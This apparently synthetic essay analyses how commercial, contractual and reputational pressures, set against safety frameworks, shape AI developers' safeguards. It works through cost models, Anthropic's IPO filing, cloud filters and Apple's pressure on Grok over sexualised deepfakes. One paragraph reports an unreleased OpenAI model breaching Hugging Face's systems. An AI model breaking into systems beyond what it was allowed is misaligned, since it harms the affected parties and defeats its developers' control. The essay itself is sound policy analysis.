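# Commercial and Reputational Motives for AI Safety Practices, and What They Leave to Safety Frameworks

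## What safety frameworks promise and what it means to credit them

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use safeguards, which are any measures that lower the chance or the size of harm from a model. One common safeguard is the misuse filter, a program or rule that checks what a user types and what the model writes back, and blocks the exchange when it finds something dangerous, such as instructions for growing a pathogen. Security controls, limits on access and delayed releases are also safeguards. Many of these companies have also published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and the safeguards it will apply when a model has them.

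After two and a half years under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, concluded that the policy had given it a reason to develop stronger safeguards. Its example was a set of classifiers (programs that sort text into harmful and harmless) that screen inputs and outputs for material related to chemical and biological weapons. The company wrote that it developed them to comply with ASL-3, the policy's stricter set of misuse and security safeguards, which it first activated in May 2025.

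The dates fit this account. The policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026) includes a plan from October 2024, seven months before activation, for four layers of ASL-3 protection against misuse. One layer is real-time classifiers on prompts and answers. But a company that wanted the filter anyway, because a large customer had asked for it or because its founders worried about bioweapons, would probably have put the plan under the same heading. Anthropic is also assessing its own policy. It deserves some credit for listing several hopes for the policy that did not work out, but its account can't establish what it would have done without the policy.

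### The parts of a safety framework

Most frameworks require the developer to apply stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of capability, a structure that Anthropic calls "if-then". METR, a research organisation, helped to originate the idea. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 and lists nine elements that recur in them, some more often than others.

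The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could do severe harm unless the developer adds protections. Nine of the twelve frameworks have such thresholds. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry when it can meaningfully help a person with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. A model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat reaches the higher "Critical" threshold.

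Developers run tests of dangerous capabilities, called evaluations, to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. They typically do this before release, and often during training and after release. If the testers fail to draw out everything the model can do, the model can appear to fall short of a threshold it has crossed, and the developer won't apply the safeguards. Only seven of the twelve frameworks state an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities.

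The "then" consists mostly of two kinds of safeguard. Deployment safeguards, such as the misuse filter, limit what users can get out of the model, and all twelve frameworks contain them. Security safeguards, which eleven frameworks contain, protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, so filters don't prevent misuse by someone who steals them. In case the safeguards aren't ready, nine frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the higher standard.

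All twelve frameworks also have provisions for accountability, though much of it is internal. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass at each step from research to employee use to public release.

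Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more have since joined them. Governments have begun to turn the practice into law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish and comply with a framework. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes comparable duties for companies that sign it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices correspond to the Californian and European requirements. Companies under these laws no longer adopt frameworks purely by choice, and they may now adopt a safeguard partly because of the law as well as their own framework.

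### Keeping a promise and changing because of it

Suppose a woman signs a pledge to run twice a week and does so all spring. She has kept the pledge, but if she had already been running twice a week for years and had no plans to stop, it changed nothing. To know what effect the pledge had, one has to compare her spring with the spring she would have had without it, which nobody can observe.

That comparison defines a safety framework's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what a developer did with the framework and what it would have done without one. OpenAI applies the same idea to its models. Its High threshold in biology requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which OpenAI measures against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A framework that only lists what the developer was going to do anyway has no counterfactual effect, just as a model provides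 no counterfactual assistance if it only repeats what a novice could have found with those tools.

A policy can be partly responsible for a safety practice. Without its policy, Anthropic might have built the same classifiers a year later, built cruder ones, or aimed them at spam and sexual content and given little attention to pathogens. In each case the policy would have had an effect, but a smaller one than if Anthropic would otherwise have built no classifiers at all.

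Comparing developers that have safety frameworks with developers that don't can give a misleading estimate of the frameworks' effect, because a confounder may influence both the decision to adopt a framework and the safeguards that an observer later counts. Gym members, for example, are healthier on average than other people partly because people who care about their health are more likely to join a gym, and they also eat better and smoke less. Corporate customers who ask hard questions about safety could be such a confounder. They give a developer a reason to publish a reassuring policy and a reason to build a filter, and someone who sees only the policy and the filter may conclude that the policy led to the filter.

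It follows that a record of compliance is weak evidence of effect, and this cuts both ways. After the first year of its policy Anthropic reported several places where it had fallen short. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval in the policy ran out, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. These were lapses. Yet a company that hurries to meet a quarterly deadline and misses it by three days may well have tested more than it would have with no deadline. (Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, to avoid rushed testing. The new rule is easier to keep, whatever it does to the amount of testing.)

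The same plan of October 2024 also contains the opposite case. Anthropic listed the security controls it intended for ASL-3 and said that many were already in place, so it could meet those parts of the new standard without doing anything new. But it may have adopted some of those controls to meet ASL-2, the less strict standard in the same policy, in which case the framework still had an effect.

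Outsiders have so far had little evidence even on the simpler question of whether developers comply with their frameworks. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) regard the effectiveness of frameworks as uncertain because there are few external assessments, little public information and no standardised audits. Better audits would make compliance much easier to judge, but they wouldn't show what the developer would have done without a framework.

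### Motives that need no framework

A developer can have good reasons to install a safeguard without ever having promised to. Some are commercial motives, which work through revenue, costs, contracts, intellectual property or liability. Others are reputational and work through what customers, the press, staff, investors or officials think of the company. Five sources of pressure matter most for the safeguards that frameworks also cover:

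- Customers: a bank that puts a chatbot in front of its clients will not want to pay for one that insults them or reveals their account details.
- Gatekeepers, such as app stores, cloud platforms and card networks, can cut a developer off from its users or its revenue if it breaks their rules.
- Trade secrecy: a rival who steals the model weights gets the product of an expensive training run for almost nothing.
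- Brand: one widely shared screenshot of a grotesque answer can embarrass a company in front of people it needs to impress.
- Liability: people who suffer harm can sue, and a safeguard may cost less than the lawsuit.

These motives are visible in framework documents. Anthropic's security plan for ASL-3 includes monitoring of access to "model weights and high value IP" as a single item, and this monitoring protects shareholders as well as the public if someone tries to steal a model. The plan also provides for a risk council that checks the security program against contractual commitments as well as regulations.

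### Two families of harm

A safeguard's purpose can help show whether it came from a safety framework or from commercial and reputational pressure. Most frameworks target a short list of extreme harms: weapons that could kill very many people, major cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people can't reliably stop them. Customers and journalists have mostly noticed other things, such as offensive output, bad advice, leaked personal data and sexual images of real people. If that division holds, a framework is much more likely to explain a bioweapons filter, whose absence few customers would notice, than a politer chatbot.

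The framework texts mostly support this. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, and it leaves lesser harms to its other safety work. It also tracks a risk only if the harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021. Abusive language and bad medical advice clearly fail that test. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks such as existential threats, and Anthropic handles other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses severe risks and complements Google's other safety practices.

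Meta does both kinds of work. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, in chemistry and biology, and in loss of control. When Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026, the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) described an evaluation under that framework "alongside broader safety testing". Bengio and colleagues write that because frameworks focus on a subset of risks, sexual images made without consent and unlawful surveillance get less emphasis, although both are prominent risks.

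Two of the twelve frameworks that METR compared are exceptions, because they explicitly include everyday harms. Cohere's covers child sexual exploitation, illegally discriminatory outcomes and insecure computer code, along with malware. NVIDIA's lists unlawful discrimination at scale next to cyberattacks and weapons. The division between everyday and extreme harms is of little help for Cohere's framework in particular, because a business customer has its own reasons to refuse a model that discriminates illegally or writes insecure code. Developers also disagree about which harms count as extreme. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* lists harmful manipulation among the misuse risks in that framework, while OpenAI's three tracked categories do not include it.

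The techniques overlap too. Bengio and colleagues describe content filters as very effective at reducing both accidental harms and misuse, so a team that builds a filter to keep a chatbot presentable has already done part of the work of building one that blocks help with weapons. What a filter blocks and how hard it is to get around are therefore better evidence of why it was built than the fact that it exists.

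And the press has started to notice the extreme harms. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The next month OpenAI said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and had paused some of its training. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the changes followed both the breach and a finding that another model, Astra, might have reached a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI maintained that it was not responding solely to the breach. That may well be true, but it is hard for outsiders to tell how much of the tightening was due to the threshold finding rather than the press coverage.

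## How much safety a profit-seeking developer would buy

A developer that published no safety framework and cared only about profit would still spend money on safety, because after a serious accident it would lose customers and have to pay for repairs and lawsuits. That spending is the baseline for measuring a framework's counterfactual effect.

Safety spending tends to have diminishing returns. The first million dollars might buy a filter that stops most crude misuse, while the fiftieth million might buy a few weeks of searching for an attack that nobody has tried yet. A developer that wants the highest profit keeps spending as long as another dollar lowers its expected loss (the probability of an accident times what the accident would cost the developer) by more than a dollar. This calculation leaves out external harm, which is harm to people other than the developer and its customers that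 the developer doesn't have to pay for. If an accident would cost the developer $1 billion and outsiders $9 billion, the developer counts only the $1 billion when deciding how much to spend on safety.

### A worked example

In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland turned this rule into a model of how much a company should spend on protecting its information. In one version, a company that spends z on security suffers a breach with probability v/(αz + 1). Here v is the probability of a breach if the company spends nothing, and α measures how much protection each dollar buys. If a breach would cost the company L, its total expected cost is

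z + vL/(αz + 1)

One more dollar of spending lowers the second term by αvL/(αz + 1)². The total is lowest when that saving equals one dollar, so (αz + 1)² = αvL, and the best amount to spend is

z* = (√(αvL) − 1)/α

If αvL is below 1, even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, and the company spends nothing.

The same arithmetic applies to other accidents that spending makes less likely. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a developer faces a 20% chance of a serious misuse incident if it does nothing (v = 0.2), and that α is 0.1 per $1 million. The first $10 million halves the risk to 10%, but the next $10 million lowers it only to 6.7%.

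Suppose also that the incident would cost the developer $1,000 million. Then αvL is 20, its square root is about 4.47, and the developer spends (4.47 − 1)/0.1, or about $34.7 million. The remaining risk is 0.2/4.47, or about 4.5%. At that point, spending another $1 million would lower the risk by about a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth about $1 million to the developer. But if the total loss to society is $10,000 million, the same reduction is worth about $10 million to society. Using the total loss in the formula gives the best amount for society, about $131.4 million, which leaves a risk of about 1.4%.

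Now suppose the developer has a safety framework and spends $60 million.

| | Spending | Risk | Expected loss to the developer | Expected loss to everyone, developer included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safeguards | $0 | 20% | $200M | $2,000M |
| Best for the developer | $34.7M | 4.5% | $45M | $447M |
| With the framework | $60M | 2.9% | $29M | $286M |
| Best for society | $131.4M | 1.4% | $14M | $141M |

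The risk has fallen by 17.1 percentage points, from 20% to 2.9%. Self-interest accounts for 15.5 of those points and the framework for the other 1.6. Crediting the framework with the whole fall would overstate its effect about tenfold.

Those 1.6 points are still well worth it for society, because they cost about $25 million and lower everyone's combined expected losses by about $161 million. The developer gets only $16 million of that benefit, so it loses about $9 million and would need a promise, or some other pressure, to go that far.

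However, outsiders don't know L. If the incident would actually cost the developer $2,450 million, then by the formula the developer would spend $60 million even without a framework. An observer would see the same spending and the same 2.9% risk in both cases, even though the framework had no effect in this one.

In this model, the risk a developer accepts is inversely proportional to the square root of the loss it would bear. A developer that bears a tenth of the total loss therefore accepts about 3.2 times the risk that would be best for society, and one that bears a hundredth accepts ten times. A developer's share is probably smallest for the worst disasters, because it can't lose more than everything it has. If an accident would already bankrupt the developer, ten times more harm to everyone else gives it no further reason to prevent the accident.

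The model is crude in other ways. Nobody knows v or α for a misuse incident involving a frontier model, and real safeguards don't necessarily reduce risk along a smooth curve. Total spending also doesn't show what the money buys. A framework could leave a developer's budget at $34.7 million but move half of it from blocking rude answers to blocking help with pathogens, and the table would not show this effect.

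### A developer that sells to other firms

The example has one firm that pays for its own accidents. But AI developers often sell access to a model to other companies, which build it into their own products, so those companies' names are on the chatbot when it misbehaves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models this arrangement with one language model provider and several competing firms that use its model. Its formula for the cost of accidents is mathematically identical to one that Gordon and Loeb proposed for security breaches.

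Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that put a chatbot in front of their customers. When a customer asks about cancelling a booking, the chatbot might give unqualified legal advice, and the agency's reputation suffers. More safety training makes such accidents rarer. The provider can do some of this training, which benefits every agency, and each agency can do more with its own data, which fits its own task better. The game has four steps:

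1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

Everyone looks ahead and chooses whatever earns the most profit, given what the others will do later. Only the firms pay for accidents. The provider has no liability and suffers no damage to its own reputation, so it cares about safety for an indirect reason: a safer model saves the firms money, and the provider can collect part of the saving through the fee. (Tsoy also considers a version in which the provider is liable, and finds it similar.)

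The size of that part depends on the bargaining. The provider negotiates with each firm separately, and each pair takes the other deals as given. A firm that doesn't reach a deal has to go without the model while its rivals use it. When there is a deal, the provider and the firm split the gain according to their bargaining power.

Competition gives firms a strong reason to invest in safety. A firm whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. The firm counts the profit it takes from rivals as a gain, but that profit adds nothing to the industry's total. With two firms and moderately similar products (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that a quarter of what a firm gains by cutting its costs is profit that its rival loses. Firms therefore tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's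 total profit.

More competition doesn't always make products safer, because it also squeezes profits, leaving each firm with less to gain from improving its product. In Tsoy's model, adding firms to a small market can lower the total level of safety. Once a market has enough firms, adding more raises it, because the provider then has many paying customers and invests heavily itself.

The provider has the opposite problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that another $1 million of safety training would be worth $1.5 million to its customers, and that it can collect half of that gain through fees. It would spend $1 million to get $750,000 back, so it doesn't do the training. The customers would be better off if they all paid more and the provider did the training, but each bargains alone, and only after the provider has invested. As long as the firms still do some safety training of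 their own, the provider always invests less than would be best for the industry. If the provider does all of it, it may invest too little or too much.

The most interesting result for safety frameworks concerns a regulator's minimum for the provider's investment. A minimum below what the provider would have chosen anyway changes nothing, and a framework that the provider keeps to would presumably work the same way. Even a higher minimum may only shift investment from the firms to the provider, because each firm does less safety training when the provider does more. The two changes cancel out until the firms have stopped investing altogether. The products get safer only if the provider goes beyond the level the firms would have reached on their own. So a developer could change its behaviour because of its framework without making its customers' chatbots any safer.

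Tsoy limits his analysis to lower-impact errors, such as toxic answers and bad advice, and excludes catastrophic risk. He also assumes that the penalty for too little safety training is not severe. His main measure of welfare adds profits to what consumers gain from the products but leaves out harm to consumers from accidents, so "too much" safety here means more than would maximize that measure.

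The exclusion matters because the mechanism depends on what accidents cost the buyers themselves. A travel agency doesn't lose a booking when a stranger uses the same language model to plan a biological attack. It would gain little from a safeguard against that, so the provider could charge it little for one. But the agencies weren't doing any safety work on pathogens, so if a framework leads the provider to do some, it won't displace any of theirs.

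### Speed and secrecy

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, adds competition between developers and secrecy to the market-failure account. The pace of development pressures developers to put speed ahead of managing risks, and they have reasons to withhold important information about their models.

In the worked example, a race makes safety more expensive because the developer loses a month of sales, and perhaps its place among the leaders, for each month of testing. If the race doubles the price of every unit of protection, so that α falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the developer spends more than before, about $43 million instead of $34.7 million, and still accepts a higher risk, 6.3% instead of 4.5%. A rising safety budget is therefore poor evidence that a developer has become more cautious.

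Secrecy makes it harder for the market to reward a careful developer. Buyers can check fairly easily whether a chatbot insults people, but not how a model behaves when a skilled attacker spends a week on it. If two developers make the same claim about such attacks and buyers can't tell which one has done the work, the one that skipped it has lower costs and can charge the same price.

### What Anthropic told its investors

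If safety failures cost developers money, they should appear among the risks a developer discloses to investors. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public for the first time. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires for such a sale, has a section on risk factors, meaning things that could hurt the investment. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that this section takes up nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages.

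Many of the entries are private losses of the kind the theory requires. Anthropic warned that failing to manage AI safety risks could hurt its brand, business and financial results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a further warning that the company might discover a dangerous capability only after release, and then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense". The same article reports that two business customers bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, so losing even one of them after an accident would hurt the company financially.

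Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. An incident that cost the company 6% of that would mean a loss of about $1 billion, the figure in the worked example. The published passages give no cost or probability for a safety failure, so this only shows that a loss of that size is plausible for a company as big as Anthropic.

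Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic as telling investors that a serious incident with any company's frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. If so, an accident at Anthropic would also cost OpenAI and Google money, and a profit-seeking Anthropic would ignore that cost when deciding how much to spend on safety. It would also want its rivals to be safer than they choose to be. Since it can't buy their safeguards, it has a commercial reason to support rules that bind every developer.

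This fits the close reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) by Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI. He takes Anthropic's position to be that it will accept outside evaluators whether or not other developers do, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

All of this deserves less weight because companies write risk factors partly to limit their liability. Investors who lose money can sue over a danger the company failed to mention, while an unnecessary warning has almost no downside, so lawyers tend to include everything. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Readers can therefore infer little from the list about how likely Anthropic thinks a given risk is, or what the company spends to prevent it.

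The warnings in the prospectus are probably sincere statements of what management believes could happen, because a company can be liable for what it says there. Anthropic's earlier talk of existential risk, by contrast, had few drawbacks for the company and helped to set it apart from its competitors, as The State of AI, a small news site, pointed out before the filing became public. But even sincere warnings don't provide a value for L.

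The filing also focuses on investors' losses, which a profit-seeking firm would count anyway. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus to cover them. Anthropic does mention catastrophic and existential risks to humanity, but a prospectus has no place for an estimate of other people's losses, and a company has no commercial reason to volunteer one.

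Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company's conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. According to the Anthropic filing, a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, and a company that the founders own will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic's leaders can therefore spend more on safety than profit would justify, and ordinary shareholders will have little power to stop them.

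If they do, the reason may be the founders' own worry about catastrophe rather than the framework. The filing is unlikely to settle how much they spend this way. Mowshowitz thinks that in it Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety, and a company trying to sell shares has an obvious motive to do so.

### Whose safety buyers pay for

The natural reply to the market-failure argument is that customers will pay for safety. A company that gives an AI agent access to its code, files and customer records wants one that won't delete or leak them, and it will pay more for a model it can trust. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists lawsuits, regulation, slower deployments and damage to business customers' trust among the ways a safety failure could hurt investors, and calls safety central to Anthropic's brand. If this is right, a cautious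 developer may earn back a good part of what its safeguards cost.

The reply is right about a lot of safety work, and Tsoy's model shows how the money reaches the developer. But buyers pay mostly for their own safety. Car buyers will pay extra for airbags, but far fewer ask how badly the bonnet would injure a pedestrian. Likewise, a bank will pay to keep its clients' account details private. It has much less reason to pay for a safeguard that stops another of the developer's customers from getting help with a pathogen. Although the bank's staff could be among the victims of an attack, the bank has little incentive to pay because its own purchase barely changes the chance of one.

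Buyers may still care indirectly, if they would rather not do business with a company in the news for helping attackers. Anthropic has had one test of this. It announced that in September 2025 it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 targets, and that a few of the attempts succeeded. The victims were outsiders, so customers could ignore the harm.

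Customers don't seem to have minded much. The Indian Express reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 the year before. Sales might have grown even faster without the incident, and some customers may have been reassured that Anthropic caught the attackers and said so. The attack also did limited damage, so it can't show how buyers would react to a catastrophe. But if external harm reliably drove customers away, one would expect some sign of it in that year's figures.

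A reputation for caution can lose sales as well as win them, because some buyers want fewer restrictions. In February 2026 President Trump said that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases too.

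Easier hiring is another private benefit of safety, because staff may care about strangers even when customers don't. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and can choose their employer. If some of them refuse to work for a reckless developer, or leave one, the developer has a private reason to prevent harm to outsiders. Staff can also see much more of a company's safety work than customers can, so a well-written policy is less likely to satisfy them. Anthropic lists the possible loss of key staff among its risk factors, according to Boston 25 News, though most companies would do the same.

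The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. NDTV reported that he quit in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. His case can't show how many other researchers choose their employer this way, but it suggests that a developer that recruits people by promising caution has to keep spending on it to retain them, whether or not it has a safety framework.

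## Misuse filters that customers, cloud platforms and app stores require

Before a large company such as a bank signs a contract to use an AI model, its security, legal and purchasing staff usually question the developer, and bad answers can lose the sale. Developers build some misuse filters solely to avoid losing these sales. Cloud platforms, app stores and card networks also impose their own rules on developers.

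### From a questionnaire to a filter

Buyers often start by sending the developer a questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a standard one with more than 200 yes-or-no questions on topics such as encryption, backups and which employees can see customers' data. To avoid proving its answers separately to each buyer, a developer pays an outside auditor and shows every buyer the result. A SOC 2 Type II report, for example, is an accounting firm's opinion on whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for its risks and how staff assess them.

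These certificates mostly cover process. An auditor can confirm that a developer has a procedure for assessing what its chatbot might reveal about nerve agents, without trying to extract that information. The certificates also appear in safety frameworks. In the June 2026 version of its framework, xAI (2026), the developer of the Grok chatbot, cites SOC 2 Type II evaluations in support of its security standards and also mentions ISO/IEC 42001. Business customers would probably ask for the SOC 2 report even if xAI had no framework, so the citation is poor evidence that the framework changed anything.

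The contract makes the developer's answers binding and settles who pays if something goes wrong. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) write in *AI Governance through Markets* that AI providers have resorted to unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. An indemnity is a promise to cover a customer's losses, so it gives the developer a direct financial reason to block output that somebody might sue over. In September 2023, Microsoft offered to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its AI assistants, provided that they used the guardrails and content filters built into the products. The offer gave Microsoft a reason to supply good filters and its customers a reason to leave them on.

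Tomei and colleagues also give a formula for what an AI project is worth to a cautious buyer, which they call its risk-adjusted value, or RAV:

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

Here E(X) is the average return the buyer expects, σ(X) is the standard deviation (how far the return might stray from that average), and λ measures how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a bank expects a chatbot to earn it $10 million, with a standard deviation of $4 million, and λ is 0.5. The chatbot is then worth $8 million to the bank. A better-filtered model with the same average return but a standard deviation of $2 million would be worth $9 million, so the bank would pay up to $1 million more for it.

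However, E(X) is the buyer's private return. Tomei and colleagues point out that it leaves out harm to other people unless somebody explicitly adds it, so protecting strangers counts for almost nothing in the formula. They favour more procurement standards, audits and insurance alongside regulation, and don't claim that market forces alone can protect society.

### Default filters in the cloud

Many companies rent models through a cloud platform, which can add its own filters. In 2025 Microsoft's Azure platform checked prompts and answers by default for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and blocked anything it rated medium severity or above. Customers could make the filter stricter, or loosen it to block only the most severe material, but they needed Microsoft's approval to switch it off. A hospital that uses a model to summarise notes about suicidal patients has a good reason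 to request that approval. Google's cloud let customers adjust most of its filters themselves, but not the one for child sexual abuse material.

A default filter also applies to customers who would never have asked for one, so it protects people whom no contract mentions. But it covers only what the platform's designers included, and a customer with enough money at stake can often negotiate an exception.

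Developers make exceptions too, even for harms that their safety frameworks cover. xAI's framework, updated on 30 December 2025, provides for stronger safeguards when a user asks for help with weapons of mass destruction (xAI, 2025). It also allows xAI to exempt some vetted users, including "large enterprise customers under contract", if it knows that their purposes are benign. The exemption may be sensible, since some of these customers do legitimate research, but it also means that a valuable contract can be a reason to loosen a filter. Governments are also large customers, and the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop restrictions on its models.

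### OpenAI's filters before any framework

OpenAI restricted how customers could use its models three years before Anthropic published the first safety framework. In June 2020 it gave a limited group of developers access to its programming interface, which lets other companies build products on its models. It said it would end access for harmful uses such as harassment and spam. Developers had to describe their product and get OpenAI's approval before launching it to the public, and OpenAI gave them a filter that classified generated text as safe, sensitive or unsafe.

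In 2021 OpenAI, which controlled access to the model behind the text adventure game AI Dungeon, found that some players were generating sexual scenes involving children. It told Latitude, the game's developer, to act. Latitude added a filter, which angered many players. OpenAI had also worried about disinformation campaigns, but in March 2022 it reported a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

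These filters came before the companies' safety frameworks, so the frameworks can't be the reason for them, but that doesn't prove the reason was commercial. OpenAI's founders had worried about dangerous AI from the beginning, and the company said it was selling access to the model instead of publishing it partly because this made misuse easier to control. It also planned to make money by selling access. Microsoft, which had less history of concern about extreme risks from AI, was filtering its Azure customers' output by 2023 and published its own framework only in 2025.

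### Rules backed by removal

Apple and Google can require developers to add safeguards because they control the main ways to get apps onto phones. MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026) reproduces a letter in which three American senators quoted the stores' rules. Apple bars "offensive" or "just plain creepy" content and overtly sexual material. Google requires apps to prohibit content that facilitates the exploitation or abuse of children, or face "immediate removal". Apple's rule is worded loosely enough that its reviewers can apply it to products the company did not foresee.

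Card networks have a similar power over websites. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after *The New York Times* reported that the site hosted videos of child abuse, and Pornhub soon removed millions of videos from unverified users. In 2021 Mastercard began requiring sites that sell adult content to verify the age and identity of everyone shown. Payment companies have since put pressure on AI sites too. Civitai, a site that hosts models for making images, lost its card processor in May 2025. The same month it banned content depicting real people, which it said a prospective payment partner required.

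Officials have tried to use this power. In August 2025, 47 attorneys general of American states and territories wrote to leading technology and financial companies asking for decisive action against sexual material made without consent. Sherman (2026) mentions these letters in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, which argues for legal action against the app stores themselves. Sherman works for UltraViolet Action, an advocacy group that campaigns for such legal action.

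### Grok in January 2026

Grok runs in its own app and inside X, the social network owned by the same group of companies. In 2025 a coalition of 16 advocacy groups asked federal and state officials to investigate Grok's "spicy" feature, alleging that it produced fake nude images and videos of real people, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer advocates demand probe into xAI's Grok Imagine platform*. That December xAI made image generation and editing available to all Grok users, according to a lawsuit described in Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*.

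On 31 December Elon Musk, who controls the companies, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. The Decoder reports that users quickly found they could have Grok undress women and children in real photographs. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including some 23,000 of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the group didn't examine the prompts, so its total may include images of people who don't exist.

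On 9 January xAI limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, whom it could in theory identify more easily. Deepfake expert Henry Ajder told Fortune (2026) that this wasn't convincing, because people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods. The same day, the three senators wrote to Apple and Google asking them to remove both X and Grok from their stores and to reply by 23 January (MacRumors, *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps*, 2026). On 14 January X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people.

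Apple made no public comment. But it had received complaints and seen the news coverage, and it privately told the teams behind both apps to come up with a plan for better content moderation, 9to5Mac reports. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes what happened next:

1. xAI submitted an update, and Apple rejected it because the changes "didn't go far enough".
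2. Apple reviewed new versions of both apps. It decided that X had substantially fixed its violations, but it rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app unless xAI made further changes.
3. After more discussion and more changes, Apple concluded that Grok had substantially improved and approved it.

Apple explained this to the senators in a letter dated 30 January. The public found out in April, when NBC News obtained the letter.

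### How much of the fix was Apple's doing

There is only thin evidence for the claim in MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* that Apple instigated the changes to Grok. The published accounts give no date for Apple's first contact, so it may have come after the restrictions of 9 and 14 January. By the time X tightened its restrictions, authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations, according to The Decoder. Malaysia and Indonesia also announced temporary bans. These other pressures make it hard to isolate Apple's effect.

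Apple's influence is clearest in the last round, when it rejected the version xAI had submitted and xAI changed it again. Without the rejection, xAI might have made no further changes, at least until a regulator forced it to.

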